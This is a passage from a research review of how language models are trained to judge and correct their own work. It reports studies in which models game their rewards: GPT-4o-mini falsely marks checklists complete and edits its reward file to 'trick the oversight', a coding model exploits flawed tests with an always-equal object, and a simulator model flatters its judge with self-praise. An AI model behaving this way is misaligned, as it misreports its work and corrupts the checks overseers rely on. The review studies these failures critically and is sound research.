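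In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from the whole batch would still have made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The errors were hardly more alike than under random rewards. Across five models from two families, updates from votes and from correct labels pointed in the same direction on average. When the researchers flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, the direction stayed intact, but flipping the same share by a single rule based on answer length destroyed it.

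The comparison leaves out questions on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong (92 of 256 for the main model). When all the answers are wrong, correct labels have no effect, but a vote can still push the model towards one of the wrong answers. The result also covers only single updates, and training with correct labels still performed better by the end of a full run.

This account is compatible with the collapses. A model that gives every question the same answer makes the same error each time, so nothing cancels the error once that answer is rewarded. The account may also explain why performance began to fall sooner in training on confidence than in training on votes. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards for confident answers, which favour one kind of answer on every question, matched the correct update less well than votes did. Several of Zhang and colleagues' models peaked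 after about 20,000 sampled answers, compared with 200,000 to 300,000 for Shafayat and colleagues' model on DAPO. The models and problems differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### What training keeps from a reflective loop

McKee-Reid and colleagues ran the experiment that most directly links refinement loops to training. In their loops, GPT-4o-mini sometimes learned to report unfinished work as finished, which it never did in single attempts. They then tested the effect of training on the successful outputs of such loops.

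The experiment used expert iteration: sampling outputs, keeping those with a high reward and fine-tuning the model on them. GPT-4o-mini went through four tasks in order. It could earn a high reward by agreeing with a user's philosophical views, by overrating bad poems and, in two versions of a checklist task, by falsely reporting that the checklist was complete. One group of runs collected training data from single attempts. The other used loops of up to five attempts with reflection, and kept only the attempt that succeeded. Both groups had the same budget of output tokens for each task, 2.2 million in total, and three runs each.

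The final task was a test with no training or reflection. A user asked how many rounds of training had taken place, and no file contained the answer. The model could edit a file that computed its reward, and the researchers counted how often it did so to increase the reward. This happened in two of the three runs with reflective training data and in none of the three with single attempts. In one case, the model wrote in its private reasoning that the edit would "trick the oversight". The original GPT-4o-mini had not tampered with its reward in 10,240 attempts.

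A strategy the model found with the help of feedback became part of its ordinary behaviour, and seems to have made a more serious strategy possible. But the comparison between the two groups is weak, because even if the type of training data made no difference, both runs with tampering would fall in the reflective group by chance one time in five. The numbers of training examples were also uneven.

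| Task | Single attempts, runs 1 to 3 | With reflection, runs 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's views | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overrating poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Checklist, with a note that the user will check | none, none, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Checklist, without the note | none, none, 342 | 78, 144, none |

A run stopped if it produced fewer than ten examples for a task. Two of the single-attempt runs and one of the reflective runs therefore ended after the second task. Only one single-attempt run completed all four tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reflection from the effect of more training on gaming. Reflection may matter only because it produces enough examples for training to continue.

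Tampering was also very rare, and the experiment used only one small model. Every training example was a case of gaming, whereas few would be in ordinary training. McKee-Reid and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Denison and colleagues found similar results when the rewards also favoured helpful and honest behaviour. The experiment shows how training can preserve behaviour that a model discovers in a loop, but it doesn't test a self-judging model, because the reward came from the environment.

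### Predicting a flawed evaluator

A model could exploit an evaluator by chance and then repeat what worked, or it could first learn what the evaluator accepts. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs of the second in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. Their rewards also came from outside the model, from programming tests with three known flaws. One flaw allowed a program to return an object that compares as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the expected output succeeds. To measure whether the programs really worked, they used a complete set of tests that played no part in the training.

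At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the flawed tests, and how it might pass without being correct. Two other language models scored the replies. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the scores passed a set threshold at about step 27 for correctness, step 47 for predicting the tests, and step 103 for explaining an exploit. Exploitation became sustained at about step 164, meaning that at least 25% of programs exploited the tests in two checks in a row. By the end of training, 86% of programs passed the flawed tests but only 12% passed the complete ones.

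The order depends partly on where the thresholds lie. In the paper's example, the model uses the special object at step 40, before it has passed the threshold for predicting the tests, and describes the trick as a valid solution. At step 80 it is unsure, and at step 140 it writes that the program doesn't solve the problem but that the tests will accept it. In this case, occasional exploits seem to have come first, then an accurate understanding of them, and then frequent exploitation.

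Scores on the questions helped to predict how often a model would later exploit the tests. When a model exploited the tests in fewer than 5% of its programs but scored high on the questions, the rate 20 steps later averaged 37%. When the current rate was 15% to 30% but the score was low, the rate 20 steps later averaged 25%. An evaluator that checked only current behaviour would have rated the first group as safer.

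The researchers then took a model that exploited the tests in 40% of its programs and trained it on the complete tests. The rate fell to 3%, but the model's scores on the questions barely changed. When the researchers restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, sustained exploitation resumed within 22 steps. Training on the complete tests had changed the model's behaviour without removing what it had learned about the flawed ones. This knowledge is not harmful in itself, since a model also needs to know what tests check to satisfy them honestly.

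To test whether this knowledge contributes to the exploitation, Beigi and colleagues removed the corresponding directions from the model's activations. The rate of exploitation fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. However, the model also wrote fewer partly correct programs that passed the flawed tests, and more that failed them. The intervention seems to have weakened its ability to pass the tests by any means.

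No one has run the same measurements on a model that supplies its own reward. Such a model may need less training to predict its judge, because the generator and the judge share the same weights, but this is speculation.

The effects also seemed to reach beyond programming. Models with higher scores on the questions gave more harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, and the scores rose about 45 steps before those answers became more common. But the models compared were copies of one model at different stages of training, and many other things change during training, so the correlation doesn't show that learning to predict the tests caused the harmful answers.

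## Training that combines self-judgement with an outside check

In the training runs that collapsed, a model could raise its reward by agreeing with itself or becoming more confident, whether or not its answers were right. Other researchers have trained models to review their work while basing at least part of the reward on an outside check that the model's judgement can't affect, such as a known answer or a program that tests the result. These experiments are the best evidence that models can learn to correct themselves, although the outside check is much stronger in some than in others.

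### Learning to revise with known answers

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the SCoRe method in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, solve competition maths problems, then told it that there might be an error in its solution and asked it to correct any error. Before training, accuracy on 500 test problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

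The researchers first tried fine-tuning on examples of good revisions. One method, STaR, had the model answer each problem twice and kept the pairs in which a wrong answer became right. Another, Pair-SFT, paired wrong and right answers from separate attempts. They also tried each method with added examples in which both answers were right. The table gives the results as percentages of all problems.

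| Method | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| No training, Self-Refine prompts | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
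| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Every STaR example replaced a wrong answer, so the model had no examples of when to keep an answer. But with right-to-right examples added, the Pair-SFT model's revisions never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes of failure. First, training changes the errors a model makes. The Pair-SFT model became better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model trains on its current answers. Second, a model can do well in training without learning to revise, because it gets the same reward for repeating a correct first answer as for correcting a mistake. When the researchers rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow.

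SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the reward depends on whether the second answer matches the known one, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempts close to the original model's. This leaves the model little choice but to improve its second attempts. The second stage rewards both attempts for being right and adds a bonus to the second attempt:

bonus = α(R₂ − R₁).

Here R₁ and R₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, preferably above 1. If α is 2, a model's total reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for being right twice, 0 for being wrong twice and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

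Under this formula, a deliberate mistake followed by a correction earns more than two right answers. The results give no sign that the model learned to do this, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus. Even so, a reward based on known answers can favour behaviour its designers don't want.

In one example, the trained model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first calculates 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaces the 8 with 1, which has the same remainder, and gets 24, which leads it to the correct answer, 3.

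The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between the 11.2 points the untrained model lost by revising and the 4.4 points the trained model gained. Spoiling fewer right answers accounts for 14.4 of those points, and repairing more wrong ones for only 1.2. The share of right answers spoiled (r in the break-even rule) fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the share of wrong answers repaired (w) rose from about 10% to 14.5%. At these rates, revision would help the untrained model only if its initial accuracy were below about 24%, but would help the trained model at any initial accuracy below about 86%.

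Some of the untrained model's loss came from the instruction, which implies to the model that its answer contains a mistake. With the prompts from Self-Refine, the same model lost only one point. Compared with that one-point loss, training improved the effect of revision by 5.4 points.

The results for code are more impressive. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. Revision raised the model's accuracy by 3.0 points before training and by 12.2 points afterwards, mostly because the trained model repaired 15.2% of programs instead of 7.9%. Pair-SFT did almost as well as SCoRe at repairing another model's programs (59.8% against 60.6%), but its revisions of its own programs lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

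Trained revision also seems to make voting more accurate. With 32 solutions per maths problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half of the 32 for first attempts and half for revising them raised it by 10.5 points. The comparison is matched by number of solutions, not tokens, so it is less strict than Mirzaei's.

The trained models had no access to the right answers during testing, so this is intrinsic self-correction. However, known answers or program tests determined the reward throughout training.

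### When the model has too little to build on

A correct reward is not always enough. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve three open models' reasoning in Korean. A correct final answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, and the format earned or lost 1 more. From each of two tests, the researchers then took 100 problems that a model had initially got wrong, showed the trained model the wrong solutions, and counted how many it corrected.

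A repeat of the experiment used models in which about 100 neurons (small units of the network) that matter for processing Korean had first been adjusted. The training examples for this adjustment were solutions by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that began in English, then mixed English and Korean, and ended in Korean. The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions corrected.

| Model and test (in Korean) | Reinforcement learning alone | With preparation first |
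|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 4 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 6 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 10 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 29 | 68 |

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, each with a 1% chance of including a successful correction. In 92% of cases, none of the eight will include one, so there is no correction to reward. If the chance is 30%, this happens in only 6% of cases. The models started out much weaker in Korean. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 67.8% of a set of student errors when the text was in English and 34.7% when it was in Korean.

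Kim and colleagues conclude that a model must be able to reason well enough in the language before reinforcement learning can bring out self-correction. But they also included examples of self-correction when preparing the models, so the benefit of that preparation could come from the examples as well as from better reasoning in Korean. Other ways of fine-tuning on the same data helped less, so the examples can't be the whole explanation.

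The reward may also help explain the weak results without preparation. It depended on the final answer and included no bonus for improving on an earlier attempt. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model on single attempts, its revisions also lowered accuracy, from 61.8% to 59.4%.

Like several earlier tests, this one used only wrong solutions, so it cannot show how many right answers the prepared models would change to wrong ones. The low rate for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K is also hard to explain. The paper attributes it to the model already being able to solve most GSM8K problems, but the test used only problems the model had failed.

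### An agent that marks its own mistakes

Unlike SCoRe and the Korean study, *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included the model's own judgement in the reward. It trained Qwen2.5 models to do household chores in a text game and make purchases on a simulated shopping site. The agent writes a short strategy, acts on it, and then lists any steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped with the task. Each listed step loses 0.1 points. The environment separately gives up to 1 point for completing the task and none for failing. The same model acts and judges its own steps, but a favourable judgement can't earn it the points for completing the task.

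GPT-5.5 reviewed the same steps as an independent judge. The agent's verdicts agreed with GPT-5.5's on 72.6% of steps before training and 90.1% after 50 training steps. The share of faults the agent caught rose from 74.1% to 89.2%, and its false-alarm rate fell from about 30% to 9%. Precision, the share of the agent's listed steps that GPT-5.5 also faulted, barely changed (80.3% and 80.9%) because faults became rarer. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 faulted about 62% of all steps at first and only 31% later, and when faults are rarer, a judge has to raise fewer false alarms to maintain the same precision.

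The agent earned no reward for the accuracy of its lists, so its judgement seems to have improved as a by-product of learning the tasks. Alternatively, its later attempts may have been easier to judge because they were shorter, averaging 9.7 steps compared with 13.2. Having the trained agent judge the earlier attempts would separate these explanations. Training an agent without the self-given penalty would show whether the penalty contributed to the better judgement.

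The penalty's effect on success is clearer, because Xue and colleagues varied its size in experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Penalty per listed step | Household chores | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| 0.01 | 84.5 | 73.3 |
| 0.1 | 88.6 | 73.4 |
| 1.0 | 87.1 | 61.8 |

For shopping, a small penalty added nearly nine points. A penalty of 1.0, which lets one listed step cancel out a successful purchase, made the agent perform slightly worse than it did with no penalty. The results for chores show no clear pattern.

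Surprisingly, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well for shopping as a penalty of 0.1. The training method may explain this, because it compares rewards within a group of attempts by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If every attempt in the group fails, the outcome rewards are all zero, so only the agent's own lists and the penalties for length and format make a difference. Leaving those penalties aside, if the agent lists 20% of the steps, each listed step counts as −2 after the division and every other step as +0.5, whether the original penalty was 0.01 or 1.0.

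Xue and colleagues argue that the small weight of 0.1 lets self-judgement refine the outcome reward without overriding it. This is true when some attempts succeed and others fail. When all of them fail, the outcome reward does not distinguish between them, so the agent's self-judgement determines the update. Training on hard tasks, where most attempts fail, would therefore rely more on self-judgement than the weight suggests.

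The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to check for attempts that only appeared to follow the strategy. It found no confirmed cases among 400 attempts, but flagged possible deception in 1.5% of the chores and 3.0% of the shopping tasks. This is some evidence against reward hacking, although the auditor was another language model and 400 attempts are too few to rule out a rare exploit.

### Self-praise as an exploit

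*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes models that simulate environments in which agents can train. For example, given a command, a model predicts what a real computer terminal would print. During reinforcement learning, a language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

The model being trained learned to add self-praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. This raised its scores without making the simulation more faithful.

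The judge in training was a separate call to a language model that the reward description does not name. It may not have been GPT-5.2, which judged the final benchmark. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can learn to flatter a judge, but not a clear case of a model judging itself.

As an outside check, the developers added programs that tested some predictions and gave each 0 or 25 points. The judge's total ranged from 5 to 25, and the reward combined the judge's and programs' scores in a ratio of 9 to 1. If this ratio is a weighting within each reward, failing the program's check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while raising all five of the judge's scores by one adds 4.5. Adding praise to a correct prediction might not make it fail the check anyway, so the programs reward accuracy but don't remove the benefit of praise.

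Two other changes seem to address that more directly. The judge had to compare fixed content, such as text the agent had just written to a file, with the real output, so the agent earned nothing for writing praise instead. The developers also passed the judge only the extracted prediction, which left out any praise in the model's reasoning. The final method included all three changes, so its success doesn't show how much the programs contributed.

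The final models improved on tests that programs checked. The larger one scored 67.1%, compared with 60.0% for the model it was based on, so its gains were not just inflated scores from a judge. Some of the improvement came from earlier training stages that did not use this reward. Among the tested models, it ranked first on the benchmark scored by GPT-5.2 but fourth on the program-checked tests, although the paper's text says second. The two sets of tests emphasise different skills, so the lower rank doesn't prove that the model was still exploiting a judge.

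### Proofs without an answer key

Mathematical proofs are harder to check externally than calculations. A flawed proof can reach a true conclusion, so a last line that matches a known answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) presents a model that both writes and verifies proofs, and reports strong results on competition mathematics.

Its developers trained a verifier to identify problems in proofs, and used what they call meta-verification so that the verifier would invent fewer problems. GPT-3.5 made this kind of mistake when it found fault with its correct calculation of Terry's yogurt bill. The developers then rewarded the proof generator for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to verify, so the developers used more computation to verify and label them. They used these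 labels to improve the verifier further without human annotation.

A trained verifier is a less reliable check than an answer key because it can make mistakes that the generator learns to exploit. Repeating the verification helps if the mistakes vary from one reading to the next. If a verifier judges a proof correctly 80% of the time and its readings are independent, a majority vote among nine readings would be right 98% of the time. But if the verifier misjudges a certain kind of proof in 80% of its readings, the same vote would be wrong on those proofs 98% of the time, and the next verifier would be trained on the wrong labels.

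*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes alternately improving the verifier and the generator as a sustainable cycle. The competition results are evidence that the method worked for the problems its developers tried, but not that the cycle can continue indefinitely without new outside labels.

### What happens without the check?

Separating the effects of the outside check and self-judgement would take four versions of the same training: one with both, one with only the outside check, one with only self-judgement, and one with neither. StraTA covers the first two, since its agents trained on the outcome reward with and without self-judgement. The shopping results suggest that self-judgement can help when the outcome reward is present. The study comes closest to weakening the outside check with the penalty of 1.0, where success was 11.6 points lower than with the penalty of 0.1, but that version still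 included the outcome reward.

Shafayat and colleagues trained a model without an outside check and without having it revise its answers. Accuracy collapsed when the reward was based on the model's current votes, but not when it was based on fixed votes from the original model. So a reward may not have to be fully accurate to prevent this kind of collapse, as long as the model can't change it during training.

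A useful experiment would be to make the same substitution in SCoRe, replacing the known answers with the original model's majority votes and keeping the two stages and the bonus. This should make little difference where the most common answer is right, but where it is wrong, the bonus would penalise the model for correcting it and reward the model for replacing a right answer with the common mistake. The experiment would show whether the right votes outweigh the wrong ones when the model is learning to revise.
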